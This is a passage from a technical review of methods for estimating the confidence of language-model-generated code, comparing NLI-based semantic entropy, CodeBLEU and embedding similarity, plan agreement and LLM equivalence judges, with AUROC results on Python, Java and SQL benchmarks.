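The method works on text because a model's answers form fewer groups when it is right. Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, the ten answers formed 1.89 groups on average when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83, and counting the groups gave 0.79. Farquhar and colleagues reported that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of task and model from 2023, against 0.69 for entropy without grouping.

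The NLI model was also accurate on these answers. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 examples by hand for each of two datasets, and the model's output matched their labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and about 95% on CoQA, a set of questions about a given passage. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared NLI grouping with human grouping on another set of questions. On most measures, NLI grouping was about as close to the human grouping as grouping by a large language model was.

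When DeBERTa makes mistakes on text, it seems to be too strict. Farquhar and colleagues found that it missed slightly more equivalences than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did. They therefore loosened the rule for short factual claims, counting two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. On programs, DeBERTa makes the opposite mistake and sorts them into too few groups.

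### How eleven programs become one group

Suppose a model writes eleven programs, one original and ten samples, to count passengers over 60 from 15-character strings. Five read the age from the right place, and the others read the wrong characters, three in one way, two in another and one in a third. A perfect equivalence check would form groups of 5, 3, 2 and 1, giving a discrete semantic entropy of 1.24. The maximum for eleven programs is log 11, or 2.40, when each has its own group. Dividing the entropy by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives a confidence score of 0.48.

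Suppose the equivalence check is an NLI model that labels nearly every pair of programs as entailment. The original program starts the first group. The method compares each of the other ten programs with the original, gets entailment in both directions every time, and puts both in the same group. That group then contains all eleven programs, so its share is 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the entropy is 0 and the confidence is 1.

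A different task, on which all eleven programs are correct and equivalent, also gets a confidence of 1. No later step can separate the two tasks, because the entropy formula uses only the sizes of the groups.

The method also misses some differences because, to reduce the number of comparisons, it checks each new program only against the first member of each group. This relies on the rule that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that an NLI model's outputs don't always follow this rule, though they found that this rarely mattered for short answers. Once two programs have been matched to the same first member, the method never compares them with each other, even if the NLI model would have classified them as different.

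### Measurements on Python, Java and SQL

Bouchard and colleagues ran this test on eleven programs per problem with deberta-large-mnli, the same kind of NLI model that Kuhn and colleagues used. On Python and SQL, all eleven programs ended up in one group for more than 80% of the problems. The result was slightly less extreme on Java, where the programs occasionally formed two or three groups. If the verdicts within a problem were independent, the NLI model would have to return "same" on about 98% of comparisons to produce one group this often. They aren't independent, so the true rate could be lower, but it must be at least 80%.

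The table gives the AUROC over the five models for three scores. Semantic entropy and the number of groups depend on the NLI model's groups, while functional entropy uses groups that come from a language model.

| Language | Scores from NLI groups | Functional entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.50–0.53, with one exception at 0.74 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Java | 0.48–0.56 | 0.63–0.70 |
| SQL | 0.47–0.58 | 0.67–0.84 |

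These NLI results are close to guessing, and the ties explain why. When most problems share one value, the score has little to offer beyond whether the samples split at all. For a score with only those two values,

$$\text{AUROC} = 0.5 + \frac{b - a}{2},$$

where $b$ is the share of wrong programs whose samples split into several groups and $a$ is the same share for correct programs. An AUROC of 0.53 means that the samples split only 6 percentage points more often when the program was wrong. On TriviaQA, by contrast, wrong answers came with about twice as many groups as right ones.

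The exception is the result on Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the same formula, an AUROC of 0.74 needs a difference of 48 points. That model failed only about 95 of the 1,055 Python problems, so splits on about 45 additional failed problems would be enough. One guess is that some of its failures were answers unusual enough for even a text model to separate, such as programs cut off before the end.

The collapse also makes calibration misleading, as with any constant score. If all the answers to each problem fell into one group, the ECE would equal the model's error rate, which is 0.09 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Python and 0.49 for GPT-4o mini.

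Functional entropy keeps the sampled programs and the formula and changes only how the programs are grouped, so the comparison points to the equivalence check as the source of the failure. Sharma and David also got better results on other models by replacing the check, which supports this. Their replacement compares what the programs compute and doesn't use a language model, so the improvement doesn't depend on one particular judge.

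### What the hard decision throws away

An NLI model produces three probabilities for each pair, one for each label. Semantic entropy uses only the label with the highest probability. The non-contradiction score keeps the probabilities. As CVS Health's *Non-Contradiction Probability* documents it for UQLM, the software library that Bouchard and colleagues maintain, the score compares the original answer $y$ with each of $m$ samples $\tilde{y}_j$ and averages over both directions:

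$$\text{NCP} = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{P_{\text{con}}(y, \tilde{y}_j) + P_{\text{con}}(\tilde{y}_j, y)}{2},$$

where $P_{\text{con}}$ is the probability of contradiction.

Suppose the NLI model gives every pair of programs for one problem a probability of 0.95 for entailment, 0.03 for neutral and 0.02 for contradiction. For another problem, it gives every pair 0.60, 0.15 and 0.25. Entailment is the top label in both cases, so each problem has one group and a confidence of 1. The non-contradiction scores are 0.98 and 0.75, so the second problem ranks lower. If only the second problem's program is wrong, the non-contradiction score ranks the two problems correctly, while grouping gives them the same confidence.

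Bouchard and colleagues found that non-contradiction had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.71 on Python and 0.67 to 0.79 on SQL, using the same NLI model whose groups gave an AUROC close to 0.5. On Java, non-contradiction was 0.03 to 0.09 below the matching score from a language-model judge, which puts it between 0.53 and 0.66. When all the samples fall into one group, semantic entropy and non-contradiction use the same ten comparisons with the original program. The NLI model therefore responds to some differences between programs, but rarely strongly enough to change its top label.

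Semantic entropy and non-contradiction use different labels, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the hard decision. Semantic entropy groups two answers only if entailment is the most likely label, while the non-contradiction score depends on the probability of contradiction. A pair with a high probability of neutral would be split into separate groups but still get a high non-contradiction score. Even so, the information lost in the hard decision is the simplest explanation for a gap of about 0.2 on Python.

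A stricter cut-off, such as an entailment probability above 0.95, might recover some of the lost information. But the developer would need labelled programs to choose the cut-off, and grouping this way would probably not work much better than using the probabilities directly. The probabilities aren't especially good on Python, where simple measures of textual similarity reached 0.72 to 0.81 on the same programs. So the non-contradiction score may work mainly because very different programs look different, without the NLI model capturing anything about what they do.

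### Whether SQL benefits from looking like English

On SQL, non-contradiction did about as well as the share of samples that a language-model judge considers equivalent to the original. Bouchard and colleagues suggest this is because SQL reads more like natural language. Their example is `SELECT height, weight FROM mytable`, which an English speaker can nearly read aloud. An NLI model trained on English might then distinguish a query for height and weight from one for height and age.

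This is plausible, but the numbers support it only weakly. Non-contradiction has an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.79 on SQL and 0.70 to 0.71 on Python, so the NLI model isn't clearly better on SQL. The gap between it and the language-model judge is smaller on SQL in large part because the judge does worse there. The judge's share of equivalent samples has an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87 on Python but only 0.66 to 0.78 on SQL.

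Although SQL resembles English, the entailment model still put all the answers in a single group on more than 80% of SQL problems, as on Python. The SQL set is small, and GPT-4o mini solved only about 57 of its problems. With so few correct queries, an AUROC can easily be off by several hundredths, and Bouchard and colleagues call for a check on larger benchmarks.

### Program length and the input limit

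Replacing the NLI model with a language-model judge shows that the equivalence check is at fault, but not which of its properties causes the failure. The judge differs from the NLI model in training, size and the length of text it accepts, and it is prompted to compare what the programs do. Length is the easiest of these differences to examine because published figures allow a rough check.

NLI models normally take short text as input. The answers in the main experiments of Farquhar and colleagues averaged 96 characters, or about 30 tokens. Even at that length, they preferred GPT-3.5 for checking whether answers were equivalent and used DeBERTa only for shorter claims. For whole biographies, they first broke the text into single factual claims, because two long passages can agree on some points and disagree on others.

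Related DeBERTa models accept about 512 tokens at a time, according to the documentation of citeformer, a tool that checks claims against sources. That documentation is third-party and describes a later model, so the figure is only an approximate guide to deberta-large-mnli. At that limit, two programs of around 200 tokens each, the length that Sharma and David report, would fit together, but two programs of 300 tokens each would not.

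Bouchard and colleagues report what it costs to compare all 55 pairs of eleven programs with a language-model judge priced at $0.30 per million input tokens. Dividing that cost by the price per token and by 55 gives an estimate of the average length of two programs plus the judge's instructions, so the programs alone are somewhat shorter than the table shows.

| Programs | Two programs plus instructions (tokens) | AUROC of scores from NLI groups |
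|---|---|---|
| Java, all five models | 360–480 | 0.48–0.56 |
| Python, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 550–600 | 0.50–0.53 |
| SQL, all five models | 800–1,000 | 0.47–0.58 |
| Python, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | about 1,500 | 0.50–0.53; 0.74 in one case on Pro |
| Python, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | about 3,000 | 0.50–0.53 |

Program length can't be the main cause of the failure across all three languages. A typical pair of Java programs fits within 512 tokens, yet the scores fail on Java too, and the only good result comes from a model whose programs are long.

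Truncation could still make matters worse for long programs. According to CVS Health's *uqlm.nli.nli.NLI*, the library cuts every response to 2,000 characters by default before passing it to the NLI model. At three to four characters per token, that is 500 to 670 tokens. Most of the GPT models' Python programs would fit within this limit, but those from Flash-Lite would lose more than half their text. If two programs differ only after the cutoff, the NLI model would receive identical texts and almost certainly label them as entailment. Bouchard and colleagues don't say which limit they used in their experiments.

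The length limit also matters for text. According to CVS Health's *Release Notes*, a 2026 version of the library added entailment checks by a large language model for responses too long for the NLI model.

### Training on sentences and shared vocabulary

The NLI model's training data is probably a more important cause. Hugging Face's *nli deberta v3 large* describes a later model of the same family, trained on MultiNLI and a similar collection. One of its sample pairs is "A man is eating pizza" and "A man eats something", where the first sentence entails the second. Entailment is a relation between statements that can be true or false. A function that returns the largest number in a list doesn't state anything, so it is unclear what it would mean for that function to entail another, and nothing in the training data clarifies this.

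Kuhn and colleagues provide indirect evidence that NLI models become unreliable on unfamiliar input. When they raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, many answers became nonsensical combinations of words from the passage. The entailment check was then right in 61% of 100 hand-labelled cases, down from over 92%. Programs are unfamiliar in a different way, so the drop shows only that accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't carry over to everything a model might write.

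Unfamiliar input also can't explain why all the programs for a problem end up in one group, giving a confidence of 1 on every problem. An NLI model that couldn't interpret two programs could just as easily label them neutral. Each program would then get its own group, and the confidence would be 0 on every problem, with an equally poor AUROC.

Shared vocabulary could explain the direction. Programs written for the same task tend to repeat the prompt's function name and parameters and draw on the same small set of keywords. SQL queries for the same question name the same tables and columns. In ordinary sentence pairs, a large overlap in words often goes with entailment, and an NLI model may have learned to rely on it. Two programs that differ only in whether they use `>` or `<` would then look like the same sentence with one punctuation mark changed. Text answers to the same question usually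 differ in the word that matters, such as "Paris" and "London", and NLI models learn to notice such differences.

No published comparison seems to have tested either explanation separately. To test the shared vocabulary explanation, a researcher could rename the variables in one of two equivalent programs and check whether the NLI model stops labelling the pair as entailment. To test the training data explanation, a researcher could train the same DeBERTa model on pairs of programs labelled as equivalent or not, without changing its size or input limit. If the groups then became useful, an NLI-style classifier would be adequate for code with different training. If they didn't, a small classifier given two programs together may be unable to determine what they do, however it is trained.

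## Word overlap and embeddings as measures of agreement between programs

An entailment model labels almost every pair of programs as matching. Simpler measures of textual similarity instead give each pair a number, and the average over the sampled programs serves as a confidence score. These measures are often wrong about individual pairs, but on Python their averages rank programs far better than the entailment model's groups do.

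### From similarity to confidence

ROUGE-L, a measure from research on summarisation, looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If this sequence has $\text{LCS}(a,b)$ words, then

$$\text{ROUGE-L}(a,b) = \frac{2\,\text{LCS}(a,b)}{|a| + |b|},$$

where $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths of the texts. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, compares runs of one to four neighbouring tokens. If $p_n$ is the share of runs of length $n$ in the first text that also occur in the second, then

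$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}.$$

The factor BP lowers the score when the first text is shorter than the second. Embedding models turn each text into a vector instead of counting words. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the texts are, and a cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

Any of these measures can replace the equivalence check in a sampling-based method. For an original program $y$ and $m$ samples $\tilde{y}_j$, the confidence is

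$$s(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \text{sim}(y, \tilde{y}_j).$$

Bouchard and colleagues use this form. Others average over all pairs of samples, which gives one score per problem instead of one per program. A third option is to group programs whose similarity is above a cut-off and compute the entropy over the groups, but this brings back the yes-or-no decision.

### Two opposite errors on short programs

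The look-alike functions of Ren and colleagues, FindMax and FindMin, show one kind of error. This is a short version of FindMax, and FindMin has `<` in place of `>`:

```python
def f(xs):
    best = xs[0]
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

The opposite error affects programs that do the same thing in different ways. These two functions both return the even numbers in a list, one with a loop and the other with a list comprehension, Python's short form for building a list:

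```python
def f(xs):
    out = []
    for x in xs:
        if x % 2 == 0:
            out.append(x)
    return out

def f(xs):
    return [x for x in xs if x % 2 == 0]
```

The table gives the similarity of each pair, with every name, number and symbol counted as one token. BLEU for the second pair depends slightly on which program comes first.

| Pair | Same behaviour | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
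| FindMax and FindMin | No | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Loop and comprehension | Yes | 0.68 | 0.38 or 0.41 |

Both measures score the equivalent pair as less similar than the other pair, so no cut-off can accept the equivalent pair and reject the other. Embeddings trained on code don't necessarily help, since CodeBERT also rated FindMax and FindMin as nearly identical. A measure built for searching code should arguably rate them this way, because the two functions are about the same subject.

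### CodeBLEU

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, adapted BLEU to programs by adding information about their structure. CodeBLEU is a weighted sum of four parts:

- ordinary BLEU;
- a word match in which keywords such as `return` count five times as much as other tokens;
- the share of matching subtrees in the two programs' syntax trees, which show how the statements nest, after removing the leaves that hold names;
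- the share of matching data-flow links, which record which variable each value comes from.

The paper's examples give each part a weight of 0.25, but the paper recommends 0.1 for each of the first two parts and 0.4 for each of the others.

CodeBLEU's syntax-tree and data-flow comparisons correct some of BLEU's errors. In one example, two programs differ only in the name of a local variable, and BLEU is 0.76 while CodeBLEU with equal weights is 0.88. In another, a function that computes an average returns the wrong variable. BLEU is 0.95 and the syntax trees match completely, but the data flow differs because the returned value has a different source.

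But for FindMax and FindMin, the structural parts make the error worse. The comparison sign is a leaf of the tree and isn't a variable, so the tree match and the data-flow match should both be 1. CodeBLEU is then about 0.97 with equal weights and 0.99 with the recommended ones, compared with 0.90 for plain BLEU. The loop and the comprehension still look different, because their trees share little beyond the function header and the condition.

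CodeBLEU was designed to compare a program with a reference solution, using weights chosen to match ratings by ten programmers. Its correlation with these ratings was at least 0.97 on all three tasks, but this compares the average scores of only three or four systems per task, so it doesn't show that CodeBLEU can tell a correct program from a nearly correct one. For fixing small bugs, the percentage of exact matches with the reference correlated better with the programmers' ratings (0.999 against 0.979).

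### Results on Python

Bouchard and colleagues tested CodeBLEU and the cosine similarity of embeddings from a model trained on code. The table gives the AUROC on LiveCodeBench.

| Score | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.813 | 0.795 | 0.795 | 0.744 | 0.766 |
| Code-embedding cosine | 0.804 | 0.753 | 0.756 | 0.724 | 0.738 |
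| Functional entropy | 0.829 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.855 | 0.859 |

Text similarity is less accurate than functional entropy, but it loses far less accuracy than NLI grouping does. CodeBLEU scored 0.016 lower than functional entropy on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.111 lower on GPT-4o. On Java, CodeBLEU reached 0.66 to 0.69, about the same as functional entropy.

CodeBLEU did better than the embeddings on all five models in both languages. One likely reason is that embeddings mostly capture what a program is about, which is the same for every sample from one prompt. The calibration figures also suggest this. GPT-4o mini solved 51% of the Python problems, and the ECE of the cosine score was 0.430, which implies an average confidence of about 0.94, so the score can't vary much between problems. Multiplying the cosine score by the program's length-normalised probability raised the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03 on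 four of the five models, so the two scores contain slightly different information.

CodeBLEU similarity is a poor estimate of the probability that a program is correct. Its ECE on Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.468, which implies an average similarity of roughly 0.44, although the model was right 91% of the time. Most of those programs must have been correct solutions that didn't look much alike. CodeBLEU can still rank answers by how likely they are to be correct, because programs for the problems the model got wrong looked even less alike.

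### Why a poor equivalence check can still rank programs

A model that is uncertain about which algorithm to use tends to write programs that differ in both text and behaviour. Suppose CodeBLEU averages 0.6 between programs with the same approach and 0.4 between programs with different approaches. The expected confidence is then 0.6 if all ten samples share the original program's approach, and 0.48 if only four do. A single pair can score far from these averages, as the loop and the comprehension do, but averaging over ten pairs reduces that noise.

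*Showing LLM-Generated Code Selectively Based on Confidence of LLMs* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) sampled 20 programs per problem from DeepSeek Coder 6.7B on HumanEval and MBPP. The samples were more alike on problems the model could solve, whether compared by text, syntax, data flow or embeddings.

Some of this may reflect the difficulty of the problem rather than uncertainty about the algorithm. Harder problems often need longer programs, which have more places where names and layout can vary. A developer who only wants to find wrong programs may not care about the reason, but a score that depends on difficulty would be less useful for choosing among problems of similar difficulty.

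Averaging doesn't help when the wrong programs differ from each other or from the right one by only a character or two. The three codegen-6B-mono programs that read a passenger's age from the wrong characters differ this little, so any measure of overlap gives them high confidence.

### HonestCoder and the value of mixing measures

Li and colleagues built HonestCoder, a system that shows a developer the generated programs only if its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise reports that it can't solve the task. Its confidence is the average similarity over all pairs among 20 sampled programs. The similarity is a weighted sum of a BLEU-like text score, shared syntax subtrees, shared data-flow links and embedding cosine similarity, with weights tuned on a training set.

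The evaluation used problems derived from HumanEval and MBPP and four small open models of the time, two sizes each of DeepSeek-Coder and Code Llama. A problem counted as solved if at least one of five programs passed the tests. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the four models.

| Measure | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.697 | 0.669 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.698 | 0.671 |
| Edit similarity (few changes needed to turn one program into the other) | 0.684 | 0.666 |
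| Embedding cosine | 0.669 | 0.587 |
| HonestCoder's mix | 0.713 | 0.683 |

The mix was the best measure for every combination of model and language, but it beat plain BLEU by at most 0.025. CodeBLEU was hardly better than BLEU, so the structural information that makes it a more sensible measure for a single pair of programs adds very little after averaging. Embeddings were again weaker than word overlap, and on Java they were close to guessing for two of the four models. HonestCoder's large advantage over the other methods in the study, such as average token probability, which scored 0.52 to 0.59, comes mainly from sampling many programs and comparing them.

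He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, retested HonestCoder on LiveCodeBench with ten samples per problem. They labelled each problem by whether the first program passed. The AUROC was 0.668 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.739 for Claude Opus 4.5. They also report 0.646 for both GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o mini, but one of these rows is probably a copying error, because all three HonestCoder figures are identical for the two models.

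Bouchard and colleagues got 0.795 for Flash-Lite with CodeBLEU alone on the same benchmark. They sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which gives more varied programs than the 0.6 that He and colleagues used. They also compared each sample with the program being scored instead of averaging over all pairs. Both choices probably help, but when He and colleagues tested them with execution-based scores, each changed the results by a few hundredths at most, so they may not explain the whole gap.

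The embeddings also take a lot of computation for what they add. He and colleagues measured about 11 seconds per task for HonestCoder, including about 7 seconds of extra model computation such as embeddings. A developer who already has the samples could use BLEU instead, with almost no extra computation, and lose little.

### Similarity groups and a different label

The weakest results for text similarity come from Ren and colleagues, who used it as a baseline for their execution-based method. They sampled 100 programs per problem from each of eight models, grouped them by ROUGE-L or by CodeBERT embeddings, and computed the entropy over the groups. They also tried a score based only on how much the programs vary in length. They tested on HumanEval, MBPP, QuixBugs (40 faulty programs to repair) and CodeNet (programs to translate into another language). The table gives the AUROC averaged over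 the eight models.

| Score | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs | CodeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L groups | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| CodeBERT groups | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Variation in length | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

The averages hide large differences between models. ROUGE-L groups reached 0.854 on HumanEval for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite but only 0.414 for GPT-4.1 mini. The QuixBugs figures are very uncertain because the benchmark has few problems.

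On CodeNet, ROUGE-L and CodeBERT were below 0.5 for every model, so the samples were usually more varied on the problems that counted as solved. This is probably in large part because a problem counted as solved if at least one of the 100 programs passed, and varied programs give a model more chances to find a correct one. Variation can therefore suggest that a problem was solved, even though it also suggests that any particular program is less likely to be correct.

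The same study also measured the rank correlation between each score and pass@1, which depends on a single program. For ROUGE-L groups, this correlation was negative, as expected, in all 32 combinations of model and dataset. On CodeNet it ranged from −0.08 to −0.37. Text similarity is therefore a weak signal on CodeNet, but the AUROC below 0.5 doesn't show that its relationship to correctness is reversed for a single answer.

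The grouping step may also lose information, as it does with NLI models. ROUGE-L would need a cut-off above 0.96 to separate FindMax from FindMin, but at that level, renaming a variable would usually put two equivalent programs in different groups.

### Comparing plans instead of programs

*Code Is More Than Text* compares plans written in natural language. It samples ten plans per problem, prompting the model for 6 to 10 numbered steps without programming constructs such as `for` or `while`. A solution that uses a loop and one that uses a comprehension should then have the same plan, perhaps "examine each number and keep the even ones".

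To compare two plans, the method splits them into steps and computes ROUGE-L between every step of one and every step of the other. It matches each step with its most similar counterpart, does this in both directions and adjusts for the plans' lengths. The uncertainty for a problem is then

$$U = 1 - \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} \text{sim}(z_i, z_j),$$

where $z_1, \dots, z_N$ are the plans. The table compares this score with two versions of a score based on CodeBLEU between sampled programs, which the paper calls basic and VR. It gives the AUROC averaged over HumanEval, MBPP and the two parts of APPS.

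| Model | CodeBLEU, basic | CodeBLEU, VR | Agreement between plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.700 | 0.728 | 0.662 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.641 | 0.700 | 0.636 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.692 | 0.616 | 0.651 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.652 | 0.689 | 0.706 |
| Devstral-Small | 0.609 | 0.669 | 0.716 |

Agreement between plans scores higher than both versions of CodeBLEU on DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and Devstral-Small, but lower than both on Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Over all five models, it averages 0.67, compared with 0.68 for the VR version of CodeBLEU and 0.66 for the basic one, so comparing text plans instead of code brings no general improvement.

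One reason is that ROUGE-L makes the same two errors on sentences. "Compare each item and keep the largest" and the same sentence with "smallest" have a ROUGE-L of 0.86, while "Keep the largest value" and "remember the biggest number" mean the same but score 0.25. The prompt suggests phrases such as "examine each item" and "compare values", which probably makes the wording more uniform but can't remove this problem. ROUGE was designed to compare a summary with a reference, where one wrong word matters less than in a plan for a program.

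Which measure does better also depends on the kind of problem. On HumanEval, agreement between plans averaged 0.71 over the five models and the VR score averaged 0.63. On the harder part of APPS, the order reversed, with 0.63 for plans and 0.72 for VR. A plan for a short function may contain nearly everything that can go wrong. In a difficult contest problem, a model can choose a reasonable plan and still make mistakes in details that only the programs would show. The HumanEval comparison is less reliable, since Qwen3-Coder-30B, for example, failed only nine of the 164 problems.

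The paper also tested whether plans preserve the information a program needs. A model wrote plans from the reference solutions to 100 MBPP problems, and Qwen3-14B then solved 98% of the problems with these plans, compared with 54% of MBPP problems without them. A plan can therefore hold the necessary information, but these plans came from correct solutions, so the result is little evidence about plans that a model writes on its own. The large improvement also fits the earlier suggestion that many MBPP failures come from unclear task descriptions, because a plan based on the reference solution shows which interpretation will pass the tests.

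Plan agreement measures something different from the paper's other scores. On MBPP with Qwen3-Coder-30B, its correlation with token entropy and with a score based on generated tests was only about 0.1, but removing it from a combination of the three scores lowered the AUROC by 0.009. Plan agreement also gives every program for a problem the same score, so it can't detect a faulty program that the model wrote from a sound plan.

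## Asking a language model whether two programs do the same thing

Entailment models and measures of word overlap compare programs as text. Bouchard and colleagues instead prompted a large language model to decide whether each pair of programs would produce the same outputs. They left the rest of semantic entropy unchanged.

### The judge and its prompt

The judge in the main experiments is Gemini 2.5 Flash. It receives a definition of equivalence and two programs, and outputs one of two labels with no explanation.

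The prompt for Python and Java lists "minor variations in edge case handling" among the differences to ignore. The FindMax function shown earlier crashes on an empty list. A version that returns nothing for an empty list would probably count as equivalent, although a single test with an empty list would distinguish the two. Contest problems often include tests of edge cases, so some incorrect programs will be grouped with correct ones.

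The judge's prompt also omits the task, so it doesn't specify which inputs are valid. In the passenger problem, `s[11:13]` and `s[-4:-2]` both read the age from a 15-character string, but they read different characters from a string of any other length. Without the length, a judge could reasonably call the two programs different. But hiding the task also makes it harder for the judge to tell which program is correct, so its verdicts should mostly reflect whether the programs agree.

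### Three scores from one set of groups

The grouping is the same greedy procedure as in semantic entropy, with the original program as the first member of the first group. Let $y$ be the original program, $\tilde{y}_1, \dots, \tilde{y}_m$ the samples, $G$ the number of groups and $n_c$ the number of programs in group $c$. The equivalence rate is the share of samples that the judge considers equivalent to the original:

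$$\text{ER} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[\,y \equiv \tilde{y}_j\,].$$

Functional entropy is the entropy of the group sizes, and dividing it by its maximum turns it into a confidence score:

$$\text{FE} = -\sum_{c} \frac{n_c}{m+1}\log\frac{n_c}{m+1}, \qquad \text{confidence} = 1 - \frac{\text{FE}}{\log(m+1)}.$$

The group-count score uses only the number of groups:

$$\text{GC} = \frac{m + 1 - G}{m}.$$

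Suppose the original program and ten samples form groups of 7, 3 and 1. The entropy is 0.288 + 0.354 + 0.218 = 0.860, and its maximum is log 11 = 2.398, so the confidence is 1 − 0.860/2.398 = 0.64. The group-count score is 8/10 = 0.80. If the original is in the largest group, six of the ten samples match it and the equivalence rate is 0.60.

The equivalence rate depends on which program the developer is checking. It would be 0.20 if the original were in the group of three and 0 if it were alone, but the other two scores would stay the same. The group-count score ignores group sizes, so groups of 9, 1 and 1 also get 0.80, although the entropy-based confidence rises to 0.75.

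### Results and what they depend on

On the study's 1,711 problems, one of the three scores had the best AUROC of any method tested in 11 of the 15 model-language combinations, including all five for Python. The four exceptions were on Java and SQL.

On Python, the three scores range from 0.83 to 0.87. Their lead over the best method of any other kind is 0.07 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 0.014 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which failed so few problems that the smaller lead could easily be due to chance.

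For each model, the three scores differ by at most 0.012 on Python. This suggests that the choice of summary matters little once the groups are good. With an NLI model's groups, even the entropy formula was close to useless. The choice matters somewhat more on SQL, where the equivalence rate is up to 0.06 lower than the other two.

Adding token probabilities didn't help either. Bouchard and colleagues weighted each program by its length-normalised probability, which is similar to the original form of semantic entropy. This lowered the AUROC on Python for all five models, by 0.007 to 0.07. The larger drops are surprising, because these probabilities usually don't vary much between samples for the same problem.

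### How often the judge is wrong

A judge can err by grouping programs that behave differently or by separating equivalent ones. Bouchard and colleagues measured both errors on Python and SQL, but not Java, by running programs from the most and the least accurate model for each language. For Python, they used the 444 problems that let them compare outputs directly, and left out cases with runtime errors.

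A group is pure if all its members give the same results, and only groups with at least two members are counted. On Python, 96.1% of the groups were pure for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini. On SQL, 96.7% were pure for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 93.1% for GPT-4o mini, but the check was weaker. It compared only whether each query passed or failed, so two queries that failed for different reasons could still count as a match.

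The result for GPT-4o mini is more impressive. Gemini 2.5 Pro solves most of the Python problems, so most of its samples agree, and even an inaccurate judge would form mostly pure groups. GPT-4o mini solves only about half, so the judge has far more chances to put programs that behave differently in the same group.

To measure splitting, the researchers took all the programs for a problem that gave the same outputs on the tests and found the judge's group that held most of them. They counted the rest as wrongly split off. These made up 10.3% of programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Python and 17.9% for GPT-4o mini. On SQL, where the researchers treated all correct queries as equivalent, the figures were 45.1% and 42.4%.

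They argue that splitting equivalent programs is the safer error because it makes the confidence too low, while merging different programs raises the confidence of wrong code. But splitting can still cause a correct program to rank below a wrong one. Suppose all eleven programs for a problem are correct and equivalent, so the confidence should be 1. If the judge puts two of them in separate groups of one, the confidence falls to 0.75. A wrong program whose samples are correctly split ten to one gets 0.87 and ranks higher.

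All these figures depend on how thorough the tests are. In *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs*, Allamanis and Yin (2025) had a language model write inputs that might separate two programs, run both programs, and use the outputs to try again. Another model call removed differences that don't matter, such as the order of a list when the task doesn't specify one. With this method, they found that about 18% of the programs that had passed the unit tests on a set of Python problems did not behave like the reference solution. They had prompted for varied programs with mistakes, so the share is probably lower in normal use. Still, some groups that look pure under ordinary tests will contain programs that behave differently, and some programs that seem to have been wrongly split into separate groups will belong apart. The purity and splitting error rates are therefore both likely to be too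 high.

The wording of the prompt may explain part of the difference between Python and SQL. For SQL, the judge must answer "Not Equivalent" if any valid database would make the results differ. Two queries may give the same result only because a column never contains duplicates, and a judge can't verify this without seeing the database's rules. *SQLGovernor* (2025) describes earlier language-model judges of SQL as leaning the other way, towards "equivalent". A judge's bias thus seems to depend on the model and the prompt as well as the programming language.

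### Independent tests of language models as judges

Language models did less well when other researchers tested them on pairs of programs written by people. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 models equal numbers of equivalent and non-equivalent pairs, so guessing would be right half the time. On Python contest solutions that could differ in their algorithms, GPT-4o mini was right 64.5% of the time, and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, was right 84.2% of the time. Prompting models to reason step by step hardly helped. When the pairs differed only by renamed variables, GPT-4o mini was right 91.2% of the time. Programs sampled from one model for one task probably fall between these two cases. They often share an approach, so they should be easier to compare than independent human solutions.

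In *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) found that o4-mini was right on 80% of equivalent Python pairs and 93% of non-equivalent ones. Splitting equivalent programs was the more common mistake, as Bouchard and colleagues found with a different judge. Some of the errors may be due to wrong labels in the data, which accounted for 17 of the 72 persistent errors that the researchers examined by hand.

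The judge gets worse as problems get harder. From the easiest problems to the hardest, the share of equivalent pairs that o4-mini called equivalent fell from 83.0% to 54.2%, while the share of non-equivalent pairs that it called equivalent rose from 5.5% to 33.3%. The gap between the two shares shrank from 77.5 percentage points to about 21, so the verdicts are a much weaker guide to whether programs behave the same on hard problems. An uncertainty score could still look good across a benchmark of mixed difficulty, because splitting equivalent programs more often on hard problems would lower confidence where programs are also more often wrong. A developer working only on hard problems would benefit less from this.

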